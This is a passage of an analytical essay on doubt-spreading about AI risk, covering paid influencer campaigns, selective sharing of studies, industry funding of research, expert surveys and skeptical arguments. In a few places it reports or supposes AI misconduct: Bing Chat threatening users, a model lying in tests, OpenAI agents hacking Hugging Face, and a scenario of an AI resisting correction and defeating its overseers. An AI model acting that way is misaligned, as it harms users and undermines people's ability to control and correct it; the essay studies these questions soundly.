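The evidence that the influencers received money is good but less complete. Urban Legend promised creators "fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations, in terms that Dowdell recovered from an archived December 2023 copy of its software. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred tracked links invited followers to become paid influencers too, and linked to the firm's sign-up page. But Dowdell had no record of payments. His search would also have found unpaid people who copied an influencer's link, although the code in the link should reveal most such copies. He wrote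 that the influencers had "likely" been paid, which fits the evidence.

Some of the articles were probably also advertisements. The campaigns promoted five articles from the website Trending Politics, which had filed four of them as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and someone created the first Urban Legend link to it within two and a half hours. An influencer's followers might therefore have read one paid message recommending another and not known that either was paid for.

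The code in each link refers to an influencer and a campaign, but not to the client who ordered the campaign. Only Urban Legend's own records would show that, so Dowdell had to infer the clients from what the posts promoted. He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and the evidence for the three suspected clients varies a great deal.

| Possible client | What connects it to the campaigns | Who else could have paid |
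|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | One post disclosed that it was an ad and named the group | Probably nobody, for that campaign |
| Innovation Council Action | Some campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel | The publisher, or another group that liked the articles |
| Nvidia | Some campaigns promoted its letter on open-weight AI, an interview with its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, or chip sales to China | Anyone who profits from the sales or supports Trump's policy on them |

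The campaigns may not all have had the same client. Urban Legend works for many customers, whose aims sometimes conflict. Several AI campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke", and OpenAI's president seems unlikely to have paid for those through Build American AI.

Other news outlets covered the investigation within days, but some ran headlines that were more definite than Dowdell's own claims. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, left the word "allegedly" out of the headline and put it in the summary. Udinmwen (2026), in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, put the network's reach at 14 million followers. Such a total counts a person once for every influencer they follow, and most followers never see a given post. Such coverage spreads a finding without confirming it. Anyone can try to confirm this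 one by following the links again, because Dowdell published his data.

### Which messages cast doubt on the risk

Few of these campaigns were mainly about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Acutus published attacks on the industry's critics. Build American AI's influencers were supposed to warn about the dangers of Chinese AI. "John Doomer" exaggerated the danger instead of denying it.

The lines of attack that Johnston describes from September mostly targeted people and organizations. Critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult", linked AI safety to the "woke left", or attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Others made a policy argument, that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

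Most of Urban Legend's AI campaigns either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke" or defended the administration's position on China and chips. Most of the rest argued for the industry or against regulation, including some that attacked "doomers". Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Chip exports can affect AI risk by influencing who can build powerful systems and how soon, but a person can favor selling chips to China without believing that AI is safe.

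Trump's "HOAX" post disputed the risk itself, and he signed it. Some posts from the 400 fake accounts also disputed it, dismissing concerns about the technology and calls to slow it down. Those posts are the closest thing in the 2026 record to the tobacco industry's campaign, because someone organized them, hid behind false identities and used them to tell the public that there was little to fear. But the accounts posted mainly about chip exports, and because the payer is unknown, nobody can say whether the client wanted the posts dismissing AI risk or the operators added them to make the accounts look like ordinary users.

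Attacks on advocates can still have much the same effect as doubt about the risk. Most people cannot check a technical argument about superintelligence, so they rely on people who can. If they believe that everyone who gives a warning belongs to a cult or wants to shoot somebody, they will discount the warning without hearing a reason to think it false. But a rebuttal has to address what the campaign claimed, so the answer to a post from "John Doomer" is evidence that he was a fake rather than more evidence that AI is dangerous.

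## How selected findings mislead, and how to check AI research for it

A company can spread doubt without fake accounts or false claims by collecting genuine studies that suit it and leaving out the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of this method to find out when it works. In many of their simulations, the simulated scientists discovered the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

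### A propagandist who tells only the truth

The scientists in the model have to choose between two actions, such as two treatments for a disease. Action A is familiar and works half the time. Action B is new, and the scientists don't know whether it works slightly more or slightly less often than A. In fact it works slightly more often.

In each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a fixed number of times and shares the result with some or all of the others. All the scientists then revise their opinions using Bayes' theorem. The policymakers, who do no experiments, start out doubting B, listen to a few of the scientists and revise their opinions in the same way.

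To make the policymakers prefer A, the propagandist looks at every scientist's results and passes on only those in which B did badly. The policymakers take these results at face value, which moves them away from the truth even as they learn from scientists directly. With 20 scientists, ten trials in each study and a true success rate of 55%, the propagandist usually succeeded, though less easily when policymakers listened to more of the scientists.

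A policymaker in the model can receive the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and his co-authors defended this as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they ran the simulations without the repetition, the propagandist was weaker, but the pattern was similar.

### How three true studies overturn a true belief

Suppose B's true success rate is 0.6, and the rival hypothesis is that it is 0.4. Each success is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the true hypothesis is right, so it multiplies the odds in favor of that hypothesis by 1.5. Each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with k successes in 10 trials therefore multiplies the odds by

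1.5^(2k − 10)

Six successes multiply the odds by 2.25, five leave them unchanged, and four divide them by 2.25. A study points the wrong way if it has four successes or fewer. The chance of that is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of

C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among 10 trials. The sum is 0.166, so about 17% of perfectly honest studies are misleading.

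Now suppose 20 scientists run one such study each. These would be typical results:

| Successes in 10 trials | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The studies together contain 120 successes in 200 trials. Anyone who sees them all should multiply the odds by 1.5^40, or about 11 million.

The propagandist passes on only the three studies with fewer than five successes. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5^(−4) × 1.5^(−2) × 1.5^(−2) = 1.5^(−8), or about 1/26. A policymaker who was 90% sure of the truth goes from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of about 0.35 to 1, a probability of 26%. They would have to hear directly about four typical studies, with six successes each, to get back to 90%.

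The policymaker's arithmetic is correct, but they mistakenly treat the three studies as a random sample. Suppose they knew that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist would have sent every unfavorable one. They could then infer that each of the other 17 had at least five successes. A study has a 0.834 chance of that result if the true rate is 0.6, but only a 0.367 chance if it is 0.4. The 17 missing studies therefore multiply the odds in favor of 0.6 by (0.834 ÷ 0.367)^17, or more than a million. Even after the three bad results are included, the evidence favors the true rate of 0.6 over 0.4 by about 45,000 to 1.

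So asking how many studies were done can be more useful than looking for flaws in the ones presented, which may have none. But outsiders seldom know the number. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could make a rough allowance for filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

### Why small studies serve the propagandist best

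Chance averages out in a large study. With 100 trials instead of 10, only about 2% of studies point the wrong way. This matters even more when the propagandist pays for research and publishes only the convenient part of it, which the three philosophers modeled separately. Suppose they can afford 1,000 trials, and B's true success rate is again 0.6:

| Trials in each study | Number of studies | Share that point the wrong way | Misleading studies to expect |
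|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 17% | 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost none | almost none |

The propagandist does best by spreading the money across the smallest studies that anyone will take seriously. They also benefit when the question is difficult. The share of ten-trial studies that mislead rises from 5% when B works 70% of the time to 26% when it works 55% of the time.

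More research may not help when the propagandist relies on other people's studies, because additional scientists produce more misleading results to share, while a busy policymaker still listens to the same few people. In the example above, 20 scientists produce about three misleading studies per round, and 50 produce about eight. Weatherall and his co-authors think selective sharing can work better than paying for research, because it costs almost nothing and the audience has no reason to distrust the scientists, who really are independent. They recommend that funders support a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that scientists pool small studies before publishing.

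Reporters can unintentionally have a weaker version of the same effect. In another simulation, a journalist reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

The simulation shows that a propagandist can mislead policymakers without fraud, and that checking each study for errors doesn't protect against someone who chose which studies to send. It can't prove that any of this happened with tobacco, and its policymakers are unusually naive, since they never wonder why all the propagandist's studies agree.

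### A minority that ignores the evidence

Honest scientists also have to argue with people whom no evidence will persuade. In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) simulated such a dispute using real temperature records from 1950 to 2017. All 1,000 simulated researchers began by giving climate change a 1% probability. Each year they calculated the recent temperature trend, revised their opinions and discussed the trend with one another five times.

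Most of the researchers looked at the last 15 years and accepted what they found. The contrarians looked at the last three years and then subtracted a fixed amount from any warming. Even people who looked at only three years at a time eventually accepted the warming, unless they also subtracted from it.

The contrarians made up 3%, 10% or 20% of the researchers, and in some runs they got more than their proportional share of the conversation. The other researchers always reached a consensus, though in eight of the nine combinations it came later than it would have without contrarians. A simulated public, which heard only the researchers' interpretations, came to agree even when 20% of the researchers were contrarians. It stayed unconvinced only when the contrarians got far more than their proportional share of attention, up to half of all messages.

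The simulated public took much longer than real Americans to accept climate change, and the model leaves out political loyalty and trust. It also can't be used to identify contrarians, because Lewandowsky and colleagues decided in advance who would ignore the evidence. It would also be a mistake to apply their conclusion to AI. The temperature record was strong enough to persuade every unbiased person in the simulation, so continued doubt was a sign of bias. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence, so someone who has doubted the danger for 20 years may have weighed the evidence fairly.

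### Where the model fits AI

The arithmetic of selected studies applies only to repeated trials of the same thing, such as tests of existing AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a company can gain this way even if its versions are identical.

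That case was about performance, but the same method would work for safety. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of its runs. A test of 50 runs will show no dangerous behavior 61% of the time (0.99^50). A company that repeated the test five times could expect about three clean results, and it could publish any of them without saying anything false.

Companies also choose which failures to explain. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had led to it. Other developers could have learned from such an account, but it would not have helped Microsoft's public relations.

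The model does not fit superintelligence itself, because nobody has built one and there are no trials or studies of it to select from. But people can still select experts and arguments. Picking one reassuring expert out of ten, as in the earlier example, is much like picking three studies out of twenty.

Selected arguments are harder to correct for than selected findings. A listener can check each argument in a briefing, but can't tell from five sound reasons for calm whether there are five equally sound reasons for alarm. Nobody can calculate how much to discount the briefing, because nobody knows how often a good argument supports a wrong conclusion. The practical remedy is to ask the other side for its best arguments instead of relying on the briefing's version of them. People who warn about AI can also be selective, for example by circulating every alarming incident and no reassuring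 ones.

A funder can also influence which findings exist. Weatherall and his co-authors describe how this happened with a class of heart drugs. The industry funded studies that measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which they did, but not studies that counted deaths. Studies of deaths later showed that the drugs were killing patients. The researchers who studied heartbeats were honest, but the funding meant there was more of their work to read. Whether something similar could happen in AI depends partly on how much of the research companies pay for.

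### What researchers have counted

The best-known comparison with tobacco, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), is older than the current AI boom. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists who would testify against rules on secondhand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 large technology companies.

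Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Of the 33 who had written about the ethics of AI, 19 had received one. The count rose to 32 when it included student fellowships, internships and consulting at any point in a career.

The other 118 professors had published too little information to classify, so the true share with grants or awards could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The broader count also treats an internship from 15 years ago the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. They admitted choosing tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which may persuade readers but is not evidence about AI.

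Later researchers counted papers instead of professors. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgments of AI conference papers for companies that had funded the work. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the employers of researchers who published on language processing. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, searched publication databases and companies' grant announcements for ties that the papers might not mention, and verified every funding and employment tie by hand.

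| Study | Papers | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 from ten AI conferences, 1998 to 2022 | A company named as a funder | 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing, 2000 to 2024 | An author who worked for a company | 28% overall, more than a third in 2024 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | 295 on social media, in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals | An author with recent funding from, joint work with or a job at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft | 49% |

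The shares differ largely because they are based on different definitions. Company employees often have no outside grant to acknowledge, so the lowest figures leave out much of the industry's own research. These employees aren't hiding anything if they list the company as their employer. The broadest definition includes anyone who recently wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if their new paper is about Facebook.

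The most troubling result is that only 20% of the social media papers disclosed a tie to industry anywhere in the text, though 49% had one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues had found rougher evidence of the same problem. Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people whom the company had funded, but a large database contained only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Because this compares people with papers, it doesn't give a rate of nondisclosure.

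The 2026 study also found that relatively few people had most of the ties. Only 21% of the authors had any, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Many of them were influential, and editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. The study's highest estimate, that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, is less secure because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who had agreed to be named.

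Industry-funded papers also get more attention. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded conference papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers without funding. This may be because companies fund better work, since they have more computers and data. Whatever the reason, readers who find papers through citations will see more of what companies chose to support.

None of these studies measured whether company money makes AI researchers more reassuring about risk. The evidence that funding affects conclusions comes from other fields. For example, a 2007 review of nutrition research, which Bosten and Kleinberg cite, found that studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion as studies with no industry money. It is reasonable to suspect a similar effect in AI, but nobody has shown one yet.

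### How to check a study

Anyone checking who paid for a study has to look beyond its declaration of interests, because authors' CVs, companies' lists of grants and the authors' recent co-authors can all reveal more. Even these sources are incomplete. When the 2026 study compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Companies also check who funds their critics. Google once questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival of Google, helped fund the group.

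The next check is who controlled the data. In 2020 Meta worked with academics on experiments about how its platforms affected the US election. The academics registered their plans in advance, but Meta had to approve every design. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone measures the pollution. The study's reviewers did not know about the measures, so they could not allow for them.

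AI companies have a similar advantage because they hold the records of what users asked and what the models answered, along with internal reports of safety incidents. An outside researcher can test a model through its public interface but cannot see how it behaved with millions of other people. Findings based on data that only the company has are not independent merely because an independent researcher wrote the paper.

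It also matters whether the authors were free to publish whatever they found. Employees of technology companies usually need the company's approval to publish a paper. Leaked documents showed that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Timnit Gebru lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said the company had fired her.

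Outside partners may have less freedom in practice than they do formally. If a company sees the results first, it can decide whether the collaboration goes ahead, and the public will never hear about the projects it dropped. In medicine, researchers have to register trials before they start, so others can see how many went unpublished. Journals rarely require this for studies of technology. Without a register, readers can at least ask how many versions of a test the company ran and whether it has ever published a result that embarrassed it.

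Readers can also compare the standard of proof for good news with the standard for bad news. In 2010 Meta's researchers accepted a fairly weak level of statistical significance (p < 0.1) when they reported that Facebook was good for people's well-being. In a later study, people who left the platform before the 2020 election voted for Donald Trump slightly less often. That result was significant at first (p = 0.015) but not after the researchers corrected for the number of things they had tested (p = 0.076), though it would still have met the 2010 standard. The correction is good practice, and the studies were years apart, so the difference isn't proof of bias.

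The hardest gap to notice in research is a question that nobody asked. The tobacco industry's research committee could fund good science for decades because it avoided the question that mattered. In the social media papers, industry ties were common in research on why users share false news and rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers away from studying the platforms, or they may have supported people already interested in users.

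*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. It searched their titles and abstracts for high-stakes issues that arise once a system is in use, such as medical advice, persuasion, misinformation and invented facts. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these. The study attributes the neglect partly to commercial incentives, but only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these issues, so most of the neglect must have another cause. Lack of access to the companies' data is a likely one.

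Their study also shows that some funders of safety research have a stake in its results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. A reader who wants to know whether advanced AI is dangerous will therefore rely heavily on companies that sell it. Those companies may profit from alarm as well as from reassurance, so it's hard to predict which way their interest would bias the results.

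Charities that fund safety research because they fear a catastrophe also have a preference about what it finds, and their opponents have turned this into a political charge. Like the makers of the heart drugs, these charities can influence the literature without corrupting anyone. They can do it by funding honest researchers whose methods tend to find danger. Some researchers who study industry influence have industry ties too. Two of the four people who wrote the 2026 social media study disclosed that Google or Meta had paid for their accommodation at conferences and that they had given a paid talk at Amazon.

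The same checks therefore apply to alarming results. When a safety group reports that a model lied to its users, readers should ask how many situations the testers tried before finding one in which it lied, because the headline can be the same whether the model lied in one of five attempts or one of 5,000.

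## How to weigh a doubt against expert opinion and evidence

Supran and Oreskes could compare ExxonMobil's advertisements questioning human-caused warming with what the IPCC had concluded by the year they ran. No institution has reached a comparable conclusion about superintelligence, so nobody can refute a doubt about it by citing a consensus. A listener can still compare the doubt with surveys, forecasts and what AI systems have recently done. This can refute some claims, such as "no serious expert is worried", but it can't settle the largest ones.

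### What AI researchers say in surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. In the 2024 round, as noted earlier, more than half of 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. Of all respondents, 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

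*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 round, which used nearly the same method. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. 68% of respondents thought that AI as capable as humans was more likely to turn out well than badly, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

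A survey from University College London seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024, and analyzed 4,260 replies. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Karanam, a member of the team, summarized the survey in the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the answer "Our survey suggests not" in the headline.

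That headline is stronger than the question can support. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. No more than 11% of researchers named any single worry, so the same reasoning would imply that they aren't concerned about misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%) either. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values, which overlaps with existential risk. But the result does refute the claim that AI researchers worry mainly about extinction.

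The two teams have criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could see the future, and they point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts criticizes the London survey for having a response rate of only 4% and reporting no effort to reduce or measure the resulting bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give the rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 replies they analyzed were about 4% of the people they invited.

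The most recent expert forecasts come from a standing panel. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. It asked them to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers:

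| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Grace's, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without ending it, and humans could lose power permanently without mass deaths. The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it 70%, and the general public gave it 35%.

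Other recent surveys asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That figure combines two very different policies, and a person could favor either at many different levels of risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security practitioners. Most of them thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept in pursuit of global leadership in AI, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Their expertise is in security rather than machine learning, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey.

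### How selection and wording change the answers

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. In Grace's 2023 round, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, on the wording that produced the lowest figure. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the people who ignored the invitation would have given that answer, to about 91%, if all of them would have. The response rate alone is therefore weak evidence about the survey's accuracy, which depends on whether worried people were more likely to take part.

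AI Impacts has some good evidence that the people who answered its survey weren't unusually worried about AI, or not by much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began answering reached the end, which means few people quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest check used only the answers of people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", who had no obvious reason to take part out of concern. Their median estimate was also 5%.

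A survey without such precautions can be badly misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard University event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times that of the researchers Grace surveyed. The wording and date also differed, but much of the gap probably reflects who comes to such an event.

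The wording of a question can change the answers even when the sample is the same. Grace's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to full automation of all occupations being possible until 2116, though the two events sound almost identical. The general question about extinction had a median of 5%, while a version limited to extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI had a median of 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the numbers clearly aren't careful calculations.

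Survey estimates of low probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which other researchers told people the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked them for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. That is a fair answer, but it's still unwise to rely on the difference between a survey result of 5% and one of 2%.

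### Concern without an agreed probability

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from some of the best-known figures in the debate. They range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, with Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%. Some estimates are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of human power, and they don't all cover the same period, but differences of definition can't explain a gap that wide.

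Experts have agreed more easily on what deserves attention. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says there is "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Signatures show that many informed people share a view, but not how common the view is, because nobody counts those who read a statement and decline to sign.

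A speaker is wrong to say either that AI researchers dismiss the danger or that they expect to die of it. A speaker whose own estimate of the risk is 0.1% disagrees with most of the researchers surveyed but, unlike someone who denies human-caused warming, hasn't denied an established fact. That speaker should give reasons for the estimate, and the listener should hear them out.

### What the experts disagree about

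Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. They used several AI models to break each guest's argument into premises, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Speakers who reached opposite conclusions disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts or whether extinction would be bad.

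LeCun, for example, expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also expects each breakthrough to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require enormously complex software to stay free of errors forever, and that a single failure might leave no second chance.

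Both arguments have a gap. LeCun assumes that the defending AI will be at least as clever as the attacking one. Yampolskiy shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety forever, which is true of most technologies and doesn't make disaster likely. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to recover from its failures.

Podcast guests are not typical researchers, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. But Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement. If people who are trying hard to understand each other can't agree, a skeptic's refusal to change their mind is poor evidence of bad faith.

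### The strongest skeptical case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case against treating superintelligence as the central problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, and they call both "normal" technologies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

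Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and armies need years or decades to reorganize their work around it. Organizations normally test a machine on less important decisions before letting it make important ones, so dangerous faults should come to light while people can still correct them. People can also limit what a system can do, even if it is cleverer than they are.

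This is a serious argument because events could prove it wrong. It would fail if organizations handed important decisions to AI without testing it first, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. The argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

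Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what would change their minds. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk with several people who expect superintelligence soon, including Daniel Kokotajlo. The two sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI arriving in the next few years would not be normal. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. A paid campaigner would have had little reason to narrow the disagreement this way.

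Most other skeptical arguments have received less careful treatment. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics of existential risk had made their case mainly in interviews and blog posts, with hardly any scholarly work behind it, so they reconstructed three popular arguments more formally. One is the Distraction Argument. Another, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, resembles part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case because it relies on people having chances to step in before a catastrophe.

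To see what such an argument has to overcome, it helps to have the usual case for losing control in front of us. Swoboda and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do, so it may pursue something slightly different.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources.
3. An AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than humans.
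4. When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, it resists.
5. By then it can anticipate and defeat their attempts.

The argument from checkpoints is an answer to the last two steps. It works if people notice the problem while the AI is still weak enough to correct, but fails if the AI hides the problem until it is strong, or if the third step happens so fast that the checkpoints go by in a few weeks. A skeptic needs to refute only one step for this scenario to fail, but people could still misuse AI. Swoboda and colleagues mention researchers who showed that an AI designed to find medicines could just as easily suggest thousands of possible chemical weapons.

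### Which doubts recent progress has weakened

Doubts about what AI can do have held up poorly. In a 2025 survey quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day.

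Experts also underestimated AI progress outside mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were even further off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would take six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd has a position to defend, since he writes about AGI and argued in 2025 that it might arrive by 2030, but he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow.

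This weakens the claim that machines can't do original intellectual work, which is one of the main reasons for thinking superintelligence impossible. It also weakens the claim that superintelligence must be many decades away. It doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still fall short of humans in other important ways. It also doesn't settle every doubt about methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of an AI society in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then has come from several methods, so it's hard to say whether that majority was wrong.

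The date of a doubt matters for the same reason it did with ExxonMobil. It was reasonable to say in 2023 that AI was nowhere near research mathematics, but someone who says it in December 2026 either hasn't kept up with the field's progress or doesn't want the audience to know about it.

Doubts that people will lose control of AI have held up much better than doubts about its ability. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence of an AI's ability, but it doesn't show whether the AI would resist being switched off. The July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face is more relevant, but both sides can cite it, because the controls failed and people could still respond.

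Even so, the two kinds of doubt are connected, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI. We can roughly estimate how much this matters from the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. Suppose a listener accepts the median expert's numbers for 2100, which are a 2% chance of catastrophe if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and treats these as the only two futures. If they think the two are equally likely, they should put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. If recent progress persuades them that the rapid future has a 90% chance, their figure rises to 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%. News about AI's abilities should therefore worry them somewhat more, even though they have learned nothing new about control.

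### When a demand for more evidence is fair

Many skeptics make no claim about the risk and only ask for better evidence before governments act. Casper and colleagues consider this demand dangerous because the tobacco and oil industries used it to delay regulation for decades. They print statements about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side, with the topics removed, and ask the reader to guess which is which. The exercise is effective but a little unfair, because "the evidence is too weak" can be false about cigarettes in 1965 and true about superintelligence in 2024.

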